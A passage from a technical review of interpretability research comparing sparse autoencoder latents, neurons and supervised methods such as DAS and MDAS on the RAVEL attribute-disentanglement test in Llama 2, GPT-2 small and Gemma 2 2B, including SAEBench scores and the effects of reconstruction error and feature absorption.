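Adding the Iso term raised the scores of both methods and drastically changed the features for cities. In the Entity setting, the average Iso rose from 51.3% with DAS to 89.8% with MDAS, while the average Cause fell from 73.0% to 57.1%. MDAS reached high scores even when swapping only 4% of the dimensions, although 512 or 2,048 directions worked best for most attributes.

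### Behind the sparse autoencoder's average

For cities in the Entity setting, the SAE scored 52.8%, the neuron mask (DBM) 56.8% and MDAS 73.4%. The SAE and the neuron mask scored within four points of each other, but their features behaved very differently. Each cell in the table below gives Iso, then Cause.

| Target attribute | SAE | Neurons (DBM) | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 82.5 / 15.2 | 65.9 / 70.0 | 92.1 / 69.2 |
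| Country | 40.4 / 70.0 | 44.8 / 70.6 | 82.7 / 65.6 |
| Language | 91.8 / 5.0 | 42.9 / 54.3 | 86.4 / 51.7 |
| Latitude | 92.1 / 17.4 | 45.1 / 59.8 | 91.4 / 47.6 |
| Longitude | 93.3 / 21.2 | 44.9 / 57.0 | 93.1 / 46.0 |
| Time zone | 91.1 / 13.6 | 72.2 / 54.0 | 92.9 / 62.4 |
| Average | 81.9 / 23.7 | 52.6 / 61.0 | 89.8 / 57.1 |

For language, the SAE and neurons have almost identical Disentangle scores, 48.4% and 48.6%. Swapping the SAE's language latents gave the source's language in only one case out of twenty, though it left the city's other attributes mostly unchanged. Swapping the neurons gave the right language in more than half of the cases and made most of the answers about other attributes wrong. Neither feature isolates language, but MDAS found a much better one in the same vector, with a Cause of 51.7% and an Iso of 86.4%.

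Country was the only target for which the chosen SAE latents often changed the answer. The SAE's Cause score for country was nearly the same as the neurons' and its Iso score was slightly lower, so it changed other attributes about as often as the neurons did. The SAE had the higher Disentangle score on latitude (54.8% against 52.5%) and longitude (57.3% against 51.0%) because it rarely changed the other attributes. Most of the neurons' lead on cities comes from continent and time zone.

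Huang and colleagues' tuning may explain much of the SAE's inactivity. They varied the size of each feature and kept the setting with the best Disentangle score on the development data. For every method, larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Changing nothing scores about 48% and replacing everything about 40%, so if no set of latents separates language well, tuning on this score favors a set that changes very little. The low Cause of 5.0% therefore doesn't establish that the latents don't encode the language. A larger set might have changed the language more often, but also changed the other attributes more.

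Inactivity doesn't account for the low scores on laureates and occupations. For laureates, again in the Entity setting, the SAE's average Cause was 33.6%, slightly above the neurons' 32.5%, but its Iso was 62.9%, compared with 83.2% for the neurons. For occupations, the SAE scored lower on both measures, with an Iso of 63.0% and a Cause of 19.1%, compared with 71.5% and 25.1% for the neurons. Both methods transferred a laureate's award year in only 0.7% of cases, but the SAE's Iso for that attribute was 79.8%, while the neurons' was 91.8%. One likely reason for the SAE's lower Iso is the missing reconstruction error, which alters the vector even if the swap changes no latent. The scores can't separate this effect from that of the swapped latents.

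The next table compares scores in the Entity setting across entity types. For each type, the estimated score for an unaltered vector is half of Llama's accuracy on that type.

| Entity type | No intervention (estimate) | SAE | Neurons (DBM) | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 48.6 | 52.8 | 56.8 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 47.2 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 47.6 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 47.2 | about 53 | about 55 | 60.9 |
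| Occupation | 48.2 | 41.1 | 48.3 | 56.0 |

The SAE outscored the neurons only on verbs, and its 48.1% against their 43.4% is hardly a success. For the past tense and the singular form, both methods changed nearly everything, with Cause scores above 80% and Iso scores around 15%. They differed on definition and pronunciation, where the SAE had Cause scores of 3.5% and 3.0% and Iso scores of 93.4% and 85.4%. The neuron mask had Cause scores of 51% and 58% on these attributes, but Iso scores of only 22.0% and 10.2%. The SAE scored higher overall because its features changed so little, and its total is only half a point above the estimate for doing nothing.

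MDAS also had trouble with verbs. Under DAS, the past-tense feature had a Cause of 92.0% and an Iso of 11.9%. Adding the Iso term lowered the Cause to 1.2% and raised the Iso to 88.4%. Training found no good compromise between a feature that changed nearly every attribute and one that changed almost none. This is probably because all four attributes follow from the verb's identity. A model that has identified the verb "walk" can compute "walked", "walks" and the pronunciation later, when a prompt requires them, so there may be no separate past-tense value to swap at layer 7. If so, verbs are a poor test of whether latents are better than neurons.

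With new prompts instead of new entities, the SAE again scored higher than DBM on verbs (44.8% to 42.0%) and slightly higher on occupations (42.0% to 41.7%). All four scores are below the estimate for an unaltered vector.

### Attributes that stayed together, and the effect of depth

The Cause-only features for cities overlapped heavily. When Huang and colleagues swapped the DAS feature for continent, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases. The DAS feature for country left the other attributes intact only 30.1% of the time. The multi-task loss raised this to 82.7%, but country still had the lowest Iso of the six targets under MDAS. Five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS) could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

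MDAS's high Iso scores for latitude and longitude are compatible with this, because Iso averages over five other attributes. The latitude feature has an Iso of 91.4%, so the losses on the other five attributes add up to 5 × 8.6 = 43 percentage points. If most of that loss fell on longitude, swapping the latitude would change the longitude in up to 43% of cases, nearly as often as it transfers the latitude itself (47.6%).

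Mueller and colleagues later found that country was harder to isolate than continent or language in Gemma 2 2B with all five methods they tested, so the difficulty is not limited to Llama 2. Their scores exaggerate it, however, because pairs of cities in their version of the test share a continent or a language more often than a country.

The separation also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues trained an MDAS country feature at different layers and tested it on unseen cities. In the early layers, Cause was low because the feature did not generalize to new cities. From layer 8, Cause was fairly high, but Iso was only about 50%. Iso rose to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

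Cause may be low in early layers because the vector at the last token of "Paris" can't identify the city until attention has brought in information from the token before it. This doesn't explain as well the later rise in Iso, which began only after the feature could already change the country. Huang and colleagues take that rise as a sign that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes the name. Their curve covers one attribute and one method, and other models may separate attributes sooner, as GPT-2 small did when Chaudhary and Geiger tested it on country and continent with single-token names.

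### Latents chosen by a classifier, neurons chosen by a mask

The comparison between the SAE and the neurons changes both the set of coordinates and the method of choosing among them. Huang and colleagues chose latents by how well they predict an attribute, and neurons by how a swap affects Llama's answer. Because the selection methods differ, the scores can't show whether latents are worse coordinates than neurons. *SAEBench* points out that the latents were chosen by prediction, and trains a mask over them instead.

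The SAE scored about eight or nine points higher than PCA, the only other method in the table that chooses coordinates the same way. But most of this advantage comes from the SAE's swaps changing less. For cities in the Entity setting, PCA had an Iso of 35.2% and a Cause of 42.2%, against 81.9% and 23.7% for the SAE. With PCA, the classifier mostly chose the leading components, whatever the strength of the penalty. The largest features did best for most attributes, and swapping them was close to replacing the whole vector.

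A classifier with an L1 penalty can choose a poor set of latents even when the SAE has represented the attribute well. Suppose that four latents all respond to French-speaking cities, one with an activation of 1.1 and the others at 1.0, and that later layers respond to the total, 4.1. Any one of the four is enough to predict the language. The L1 penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the first latent, because a stronger activation needs a smaller weight for the same result. If Tokyo activates none of the four, swapping that one latent from Tokyo into Paris lowers the total from 4.1 to 3.0, and Llama will probably still answer "French". Cause would then be low and Iso high, like the SAE's scores for language. A mask trained on swaps would keep adding latents until the answer changed.

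Studies of steering make this explanation more plausible. In steering, researchers amplify a latent during text generation to push the output toward a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, separates latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that influence the model's output. Amplifying a latent strongly linked to the input but only weakly to the output had no meaningful effect on the text. A classifier trained on activations can't distinguish the two kinds of latent.

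Steering results depend heavily on which latents are used. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing latents by their effect on the output raised the steering scores of three language models from 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 to 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behavior are not the best set for steering toward that behavior. It suggests adding other latents that point in a similar direction, since SAEs often split one concept among several latents, as with the French-speaking cities. However, steering has no equivalent of the Iso score, so these results don't show how much a better choice of latents would have raised the SAE's Disentangle score.

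Comparing RLAP with DAS in the table gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Both learn linear subspaces of the same sizes, but RLAP learns them from labels and DAS from swaps. DAS scored 7.7 points higher on new entities and 6.4 points higher on new prompts. If choosing latents by swaps had brought the same gains, the SAE's scores would have risen from 48.6% and 46.8% to about 56% and 53%, above DBM's 52.2% and 49.8%. Latents might well have gained less, because a mask can only choose among directions that the SAE has already fixed, whereas DAS can adjust its directions freely. Still, the difference in selection is large enough to have reversed the order of latents and neurons.

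It is harder to argue that better selection would have closed the gap to MDAS, which scored 11.5 points above the SAE on new entities and 18.8 points above on new prompts. Part of that gap may come from the SAE's small training set. It was trained on one vector from each of 100,000 sentences, or about six vectors per latent, while *SAEBench* trained its SAEs on 500 million tokens. But every vector came from the name of an entity of the right type, so the SAE could use all of its latents for cities, or for verbs. Unfamiliar entities don't seem to have been the main problem, because the SAE scored slightly higher on new entities than on new prompts.

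Later in 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger ran a fairer comparison on GPT-2 small. They trained the same mask over neurons and over SAE latents, using SAEs that other groups had released.

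## Public sparse autoencoders against neurons in GPT-2 small (2024)

The Llama 2 experiments used a classifier to select SAE latents and a trained mask to select neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger trained the same kind of mask for every set of coordinates, so latents and neurons were both selected by how swapping them affected the model's answers. The training examples included questions about both attributes, so each mask was also trained to leave the other attribute unchanged, like the multi-task masks on Llama 2.

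### Forty cities and four autoencoders

GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 entries. It contains little information about cities, so Chaudhary and Geiger tested only country and continent. Their prompts start with five completed examples (Toronto, Beijing, Miami, Santiago and London) and end with a sentence such as "Paris is a city in the country of". The 40 cities that passed their filter gave 1,600 swaps with country as the target and 1,600 with continent. They used 70% of the swaps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They split the swaps rather than the cities, so the test cities almost certainly appeared in training too. They chose this split to give the SAEs the best chance of success.

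The four SAEs were already public. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. OpenAI's is a top-k SAE, which sets all but the k most active latents to zero. The other two come from Apollo Research, which trained them "end to end" (e2e) with a loss that also penalizes any change in GPT-2's output when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. The loss for one of them (e2e+ds) also penalizes changes in the hidden vectors of later layers. The Apollo SAEs exist only for layers 1, 5 and 9. As a supervised reference, Chaudhary and Geiger trained DAS, which learns a rotation of the whole space together with a mask over the rotated coordinates.

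The tables give percentages. With only two attributes, Iso depends on just the one that isn't the target.

**Layer 1**

| Feature space | Country: Cause / Iso | Country: Disentangle | Continent: Cause / Iso | Continent: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 71 | 48 / 97 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 | 94 / 99 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 / 51 | 73 | 49 / 97 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 / 36 | 43 | 37 / 52 | 45 |
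| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84 / 24 | 54 | 24 / 81 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86 / 33 | 59 | 32 / 82 | 57 |

**Layer 5**

| Feature space | Country: Cause / Iso | Country: Disentangle | Continent: Cause / Iso | Continent: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 97 / 49 | 73 | 46 / 98 | 72 |
| DAS | 98 / 91 | 94 | 93 / 99 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 88 / 53 | 70 | 48 / 91 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 79 / 48 | 64 | 45 / 79 | 62 |
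| Both Apollo SAEs | 66 / 22 | 44 | 18 / 61 | 39–40 |

"No better than neurons" here means that, with a mask trained in the same way, the best of the four SAEs scored within three points of the neurons, slightly above them at layer 1 and slightly below at layer 5. About 320 test swaps per target are too few to reliably distinguish scores that close. The other three SAEs scored 9 to 33 points below the neurons. These results don't show that neurons separate country from continent well, since DAS scored more than 20 points higher on the same vectors. They also don't measure how easily a person can interpret a latent.

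The directions DAS found in GPT-2 small work for these 40 cities but may not work for others. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, compared with 768 for a mask over neurons, and the test used cities DAS had already seen. On Llama 2, with unseen cities and six attributes, multi-task DAS scored only 73%. In GPT-2 small, the DAS score stays near 95% for the first seven layers and then falls, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving information about the city away from the city's token.

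### The neuron baseline

At layer 1, the country mask swaps 89% of the neurons, which is close to replacing the whole vector. It nearly always changes the country, but it preserves the continent only 46% of the time. Some of that 46% comes from pairs of cities on the same continent, where even replacing the whole vector gives the right answer.

The share of same-continent pairs depends on which cities are used. Forty cities spread as evenly as possible over six continents would give 17% same-continent pairs, counting each city paired with itself. A lopsided list could account for the whole figure. With 24 cities on one continent, 12 on a second and 4 on a third, the share is (24² + 12² + 4²)/1,600 = 46%. The next table gives results for four possible shares, assuming the swap always gives the right continent for same-continent pairs. The last column assumes that replacing the whole vector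 transfers everything.

| Same-continent pairs | Continent kept on the other pairs | Disentangle score of a full replacement, country target |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 35% | 58 |
| 26% | 27% | 63 |
| 36% | 16% | 68 |
| 46% | 0% | 73 |

In the last row, the neuron mask does not separate the attributes at all, and its score of 71 is slightly worse than that of a full replacement.

Two pieces of evidence support the middle rows. First, Muratore and Mathis's random swaps on a later version of RAVEL implied that 22–24% of pairs shared a continent, or 24–26% for a list of 40 cities if each city is also paired with itself. Second, after the country swap with the Apollo SAEs at layer 5, the continent was right in only 22% of cases. Passing a single city through these SAEs left at least 61% of the model's answers correct. If the model does about as well on a mixture of two cities on one continent, same-continent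 pairs make up at most 0.22/0.61, or 36%, of all pairs. This limit is rough because the model may well do worse on mixtures. Still, more than half of the neurons' 46% probably comes from pairs that required no separation.

Chaudhary and Geiger draw the score of the empty intervention as a dotted line. With continent as the target, the line is at 58 or higher. With country as the target, changing nothing gets the country right only on same-country pairs, so the guaranteed minimum is 51, which comes from the cities paired with themselves. This lower line is too lenient a comparison for the country mask, because a full replacement scores as much on country as an empty intervention does on continent. The continent line is therefore the better comparison for the neurons on both targets. If 26% of pairs share a continent, that line is at 63, and the neurons' score is about a quarter of the way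 from there to the DAS score.

The agreement between the neurons' two scores, 71 and 72, adds little evidence because the continent test is almost the country test in reverse. Copying 89% of Tokyo's neurons into Paris gives the same vector as copying the other 11% of Paris's neurons into Tokyo, and the right answers are Japan and Europe in both cases. The tests differ slightly because the original city's vector has already affected the model's processing of later words in the earliest layers. The trained masks show the symmetry at layer 1, where the country mask swaps 89% of neurons and the continent mask swaps 12%. For DAS coordinates, the figures are 76% and 21%.

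### Damage from decoding

An SAE can also lose points before any swap. To measure this, Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the city's hidden vector with its SAE reconstruction, without swapping anything, and counted how often GPT-2 still answered correctly. Each cell gives the percentage for the country dataset, then the continent dataset. Without the replacement, every figure would be 100, because they had kept only cities for which GPT-2 answered correctly.

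| Layer | OpenAI | Bloom | Apollo (e2e) | Apollo (e2e+ds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 95 | 56 / 47 | 67 / 35 | 1 / 0 |
| 5 | 88 / 90 | 77 / 86 | 84 / 76 | 83 / 61 |
| 9 | 91 / 96 | 67 / 51 | 95 / 95 | 88 / 91 |

At layer 1, the Bloom SAE loses about half of the answers, so its score of 43 is almost no evidence of whether its latents separate the two attributes. The swaps clearly went through the decoder without correction for the reconstruction error. With a correction, a mask that swapped nothing would have scored at least 51 on country and 58 on continent, and the Bloom SAE scored below both.

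The e2e+ds SAE leaves 1% of answers intact when it reconstructs a city at layer 1, yet the country swap through the same SAE gives the right country 86% of the time. Choosing between two cities' latents can hardly restore knowledge that the decoder removes, so one of these measurements is probably faulty.

The Bloom results also raise doubts about the setup. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes an SAE for each layer with about 25,000 latents, trained on 300 million tokens. The one for layer 1 explained 98.4% of the variance in the hidden vectors, and replacing those vectors with its reconstructions raised GPT-2's average prediction loss only from 3.3 to 3.33. An average over ordinary web text could hide the loss of many facts about cities, since few tokens depend on them. But the results for later layers look wrong in a way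 that averaging can't explain. At layer 10, Bloom reported 91% of variance explained, while Chaudhary and Geiger measured a reconstruction loss about 160 times that of the OpenAI SAE. If both figures were right and ordinary text were a fair guide to city names, the OpenAI SAE would have to explain more than 99.9% of the variance.

A layer mismatch may be responsible. Neuronpedia, an online catalog of SAE latents, lists Bloom's layer 5 SAE as attached to the input of block 5, but Chaudhary and Geiger took their vectors after the block. If they matched SAEs to vectors by layer number, each Bloom SAE received vectors from one block later than those it was trained on. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, the Bloom scores are a poor measure of the SAEs.

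Reconstruction loss alone also predicts the damage poorly. At layer 11, the last one, the Bloom SAE has its largest loss, but it preserves every answer because no later layer uses the vector at the city's token. At layer 5, the Apollo SAEs' losses are more than double Bloom's, but they preserve a similar share of the answers. Chaudhary and Geiger see this as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps preserve the information the model needs. A reconstruction can be nearly harmless. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved hidden vectors step by step toward a target and recorded where the model's output changed fastest. The average distance was 41.1 when the target was another real vector, 41.5 when it was that vector's SAE reconstruction and 52.5 when it was random.

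The OpenAI SAE's failure to separate the attributes at layer 1 is the best evidence against SAE latents in the experiment. Its country swap works 95% of the time, but it preserves the continent in only 51% of cases, compared with 93% for DAS. This difference accounts for almost all of its deficit. Decoding damage can't explain the result, because its reconstructions lose only about 5% of the answers.

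Chaudhary and Geiger used single-token names to simplify the task, but this choice may have contributed to the failure. An SAE can keep its activations sparse by giving a frequent token its own latent. A latent for "Paris" would encode both France and Europe, so no mask could separate them. Such latents seem especially likely at layer 1, where the model has done little processing beyond the token itself.

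### Adding the error back

The usual remedy for decoding damage is to leave the original vector in place and add only the change that the swap makes to the reconstruction. Let $D$ be the decoder, $f_{\text{base}}$ the base's latent activations, and $f_{\text{mix}}$ the activations after the swap. Then

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + D(f_{\text{mix}}) - D(f_{\text{base}}) = D(f_{\text{mix}}) + \varepsilon_{\text{base}},$$

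where $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ is the base's reconstruction error. If no latent changes, the vector doesn't change either. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses this formula to edit models that control robots. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does the same in an image model, because decoding the edited latents directly would mix reconstruction errors into the effect of the edit.

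The drawback for attribute tests is that the error never moves. Suppose the tester swaps every latent. The result is then

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{source}} - \varepsilon_{\text{source}} + \varepsilon_{\text{base}},$$

so whatever the SAE failed to capture about Paris stays in place, and the corresponding part of Tokyo never arrives. In the two-entry model from the first section, the SAE shrank all activations by a tenth. Swapping all its latents and adding the base's error gives a country value of 1.1 and a language value of −0.8, where the source has 1 and −1. The language has moved only nine tenths of the way.

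Real errors may hold back more than a fixed tenth. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original vector predicts a large fraction of the error. Such errors could well contain some of the information about a city's country. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which also keeps the error from before the intervention, acknowledges that its patches omit the change in the error.

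Adding the error back would therefore tend to raise Iso and could limit Cause. It would raise the scores of the Bloom and Apollo SAEs at layer 1 without making their latents better at separating attributes, since an untouched vector already scores above 50. A tester could instead treat the error as one more coordinate for the mask to swap or keep, but the error may contain both attributes, and swapping it would then change both.

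### Latents that span the right subspaces

Chaudhary and Geiger argue from the DAS result that an SAE could do as well as DAS if its latents spanned the subspaces for country and continent. Taken literally, this condition is too weak. The 768 neurons span the entire hidden space, including both subspaces, but score 71.

The argument does work under a stronger condition. Let $S$ be the subspace that DAS swaps, and suppose that every latent active on these cities has a decoder direction either entirely inside $S$ or entirely at right angles to it. Suppose also that the SAE reconstructs each vector exactly. The latents inside $S$ then add up to the part of the vector inside $S$ (apart from a constant offset that is the same for every city), and the others add up to the rest. Swapping the first group gives

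$$\tilde h = P_S\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-P_S)\,h_{\text{base}},$$

where $P_S$ keeps the part of a vector inside $S$. This is exactly the DAS swap, so the scores must be equal, however the encoder divides the work among the latents.

With an imperfect SAE that decodes without correction, the result differs from the DAS swap by the SAE's error on the source inside $S$ and its error on the base outside $S$. The condition on directions is harder to meet, because nothing in SAE training favors it. A latent that points partly along "France" and partly along "Europe" breaks it, and the sparsity penalty somewhat favors such latents when two attributes occur together. However, an SAE has some latitude. At layer 1, $S$ has about 580 dimensions for the country target, but 40 cities can't differ along nearly that many directions. The latents need to sort only the directions along which these cities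 differ, and any other split that works would do as well as the one DAS found.

So DAS shows that a good linear split of these vectors exists. It doesn't show that training for sparsity will find that split.

### Supervised dictionaries for names

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran an earlier experiment on GPT-2 small, with a different task and a more flexible way of choosing latents. The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two names comes first. They edited vectors inside the attention heads that earlier research had found to carry out this task, instead of editing the residual stream.

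Their reference is a supervised dictionary, which they built by simple averaging. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average vector over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's:

$$a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}.$$

They then compare the model's next word with the one it gives when they insert the vector from a real prompt about Anna. The two agreed more than 80% of the time. For the subject's name, the unedited model often agreed as well, so agreement on that attribute is weak evidence. Averaging does not search for directions that produce a desired output, so there is less reason than with DAS to suspect that the method itself created the separation it reports.

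For the SAEs, an algorithm chose a few latents to remove and a few to add so that the edited vector came as close as possible to the real one. It could choose different latents for every prompt. This makes the test much easier to pass than one using RAVEL-style masks, which must use the same latents for every pair of cities. The edits also started from the original vector, which preserves the reconstruction error. Starting from the reconstruction gave worse results.

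Standard SAEs performed poorly in the 2024 version. Makelov and colleagues trained some only on prompts for this task and others on web text. The task-trained SAEs could change which name came first and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they needed more latents than the supervised edits did. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more latents, and some edits replaced nearly everything in the reconstruction. The web-text SAEs performed about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at random values.

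Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in the conference version of the same paper, after adding two newer designs, top-k SAEs and gated SAEs. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. When trained on the task, both designs were competitive with the supervised dictionary when the algorithm removed one latent and added one, which is the size of a supervised edit. The top-k SAEs used three active latents per vector, matching the three attributes. On another task, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, exchanging two latents of a standard task-trained SAE gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

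These successes don't contradict the results on cities. Prompts for the name task vary in little besides the three attributes, so an SAE trained on them has little else to represent, whereas the public SAEs had to cover all kinds of text. The design of the SAE matters too. The top-k SAE was the best of the four in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, but it still did no better than neurons.

Makelov and colleagues also ran a smaller test that more closely resembles the one on cities. It used two attributes in the residual stream, and the top-k SAEs were trained on the model's own training data instead of on prompts for the task. But the model had only 33 million parameters, and its training data consisted of simple children's stories. Each story mentions a child's favorite animal and favorite sport. With the supervised dictionary, the model ranked the new animal above the other animals in 73% of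 cases, close to the 77.1% it reached with a real vector. The sport stayed correct in 82.8% of cases, compared with 85.5% without an edit. Changing up to eight SAE latents did not reproduce the full effect.

Makelov and colleagues' work on names suggests another reason why an SAE may separate one attribute and miss another. In one attention head, the vectors contained both names, and the directions for the indirect object were slightly longer than those for the subject. Across many training settings, the SAEs learned latents for most of the 216 names as indirect object but for at most 22 as subject. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object directions, more subject latents appeared. If country directions in GPT-2 small are longer than continent directions, the same bias toward longer directions could help explain why the OpenAI SAE controls the country much better than the continent.

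## The RAVEL score in SAEBench (2025–2026)

Chaudhary and Geiger compared four SAEs in GPT-2 small. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues made that procedure routine by including it as one of eight evaluations in *SAEBench*, and they trained more than 200 SAEs to compare. Each SAE gets a single RAVEL score, and researchers who propose a new kind of SAE now cite that score as evidence for it.

### From a test to a score

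The tester trains one binary mask for each target attribute, such as a city's country. Each swap is an interchange intervention with the SAE as featurizer. The tester encodes the hidden vectors of both entities, copies the latents that the mask selects from the source to the base, and replaces the base's hidden vector with the decoded result.

Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples. In half of them the target attribute should take the source's value, and in the other half a different attribute should keep the base's value. They train for two passes over the examples, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.0001. The published settings include no penalty on large masks, so a mask can swap every latent that helps. They compute the Cause and Iso (called "Isolation" in SAEBench) scores on another 3,000 examples, and the final score is the average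 of the two.

The table lists the departures from the test that Huang and colleagues ran on SAEs in 2024.

| | Original RAVEL | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 for cities and 7 for the rest | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 |
| Entity types | Five | Cities and Nobel laureates |
| Attributes | Four to six per type | Country, continent and language; country of birth, field and gender |
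| Entities and templates | 800 and 90 for cities, 600 and 60 for laureates | The 500 and 90 that the model answers best |
| SAE training data | 100,000 sentences about one entity type | 500 million tokens of general text |
| Choice of latents | Classifier that predicts the attribute | Mask trained on swaps, for both Cause and Iso |
| Test cases | New entities or new templates | Examples not used to train the mask |

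The shorter list of attributes makes high scores easier to reach. It leaves out latitude and longitude, which no method could separate in Llama 2, and verbs, on which every method did badly. The test cases may also be easier. Karvonen and colleagues keep training and test examples apart but don't mention holding out whole cities or templates, so the mask may have been trained on every test city. An SAE that scores 0.70 here has not necessarily improved on the 48.6% that Huang and colleagues reported.

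Karvonen and colleagues still decode without adding back the reconstruction error, although they add it back in some of their other evaluations. When they tried adding it back for RAVEL, the Cause score fell, and the Disentangle score often dropped by about 0.02. One would expect this if the error contains part of the base city's attribute.

### Scores on Gemma 2 2B

Three studies from 2026 ran the evaluation on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a design called BeFOND. All three studies trained BatchTopK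 SAEs, a kind of top-k SAE that limits the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

| Featurizer | Latents | Cause | Iso | Disentangle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, decoder directions shuffled | 16,000 | | | 0.290 | Chanin |
| Gemma Scope | 16,000 | 0.655 | 0.736 | 0.696 | Chanin |
| Gemma Scope | 65,000 | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 | Chanin |
| Gemma Scope | 524,000 | | | 0.756 | Vafaii and colleagues |
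| BatchTopK | 74,000 | | | 0.72–0.74 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| BatchTopK | 524,000 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 | Vafaii and colleagues |
| BeFOND | 16,000 | | | 0.786 | Vafaii and colleagues |
| BeFOND | 524,000 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 | Vafaii and colleagues |
| DAS and a mask, trained together | | | | 0.87 | SAEBench |

With the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, the swap fails to set the target attribute about a third of the time and spoils about a quarter of the other answers. Karvonen and colleagues don't report a score for an intervention that changes nothing, which would show how much of the 0.706 comes from separating attributes. Muratore and Mathis made random swaps in the same model, on the same three city attributes, and these averaged about 55%. If SAEBench pairs its cities in a similar way, this SAE is only about halfway from a random swap to the supervised reference. The laureates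 may raise the baseline further, because most of them are men and, if pairs can share a value, leaving the vector alone will usually give the right gender.

Scores rise with L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers usually train SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, but in *SAEBench* RAVEL scores were higher at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues conjecture that an SAE with few active latents has to combine several concepts in each one. Scores may also rise because a higher L0 makes the decoded vector more accurate. The experiment with the reconstruction error doesn't show which explanation is right. Adding the error back repairs the decoding damage but also weakens the swap, and the lower scores show only that the second effect was larger. Whatever the cause, a new SAE can outscore others just by having more active latents. The package documentation, SAE Bench's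 *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore recommends comparing designs over a range of L0 values.

Width has a smaller effect. The Gemma Scope scores in the table rise with the number of latents, but the amount of training data also differs, with 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAE and 8 billion for the others. Vafaii and colleagues trained several designs on the same 50 million tokens at widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents. The ordinary designs largely leveled off, while BeFOND kept improving.

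Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores in SAEBench at a width of 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. Above an L0 of 200 they often had no advantage, and according to an update to *SAEBench*, their overall lead may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. But when Vafaii and colleagues trained larger dictionaries, with 524,000 latents, BatchTopK was the best of the ordinary designs, ahead of a Matryoshka version. Their SAEs had a tenth as much training data and used rescaled hidden vectors, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it limits how far that finding can be generalized.

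BeFOND differs from an ordinary SAE in how it computes activations. An ordinary encoder usually computes each latent's activation once, from a fixed projection of the hidden vector. If the directions for "France" and "French-speaking" overlap, Montreal will partly activate the latent for France. BeFOND adjusts all activations together over ten rounds, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Once "Canada" and "French-speaking" account for the vector, the activation for France can fall. Another iterative method, trained with a standard optimizer, scored only 0.685, so repeated adjustment alone isn't enough for a high score. BeFOND also learns its directions with a different rule. Its activations are probabilities rather than amounts with exact zeros, which makes it harder to compare with other SAEs at the same L0.

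### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents. A small SAE might have one latent for French cities, while a larger one has separate latents for Paris, for Riviera resorts and for towns in wine regions. The mask must then include all of these latents to be able to change any French city's country to Japan. SAEBench doesn't limit the number of latents in the mask, so this is a less serious problem than it would be if the tester could swap only a few. Splitting does more harm when it produces latents for single cities, because no mask can separate attributes of Paris that share one latent.

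Feature absorption affects pairs of concepts in which one implies the other. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of India and Asia. If an SAE has a latent for each, both must be active on every Indian city. The SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the direction for Asia to the India latent and leaving the Asia latent inactive on Indian cities. The reconstruction is the same, but the latent labeled "Asia" now represents "Asia except India".

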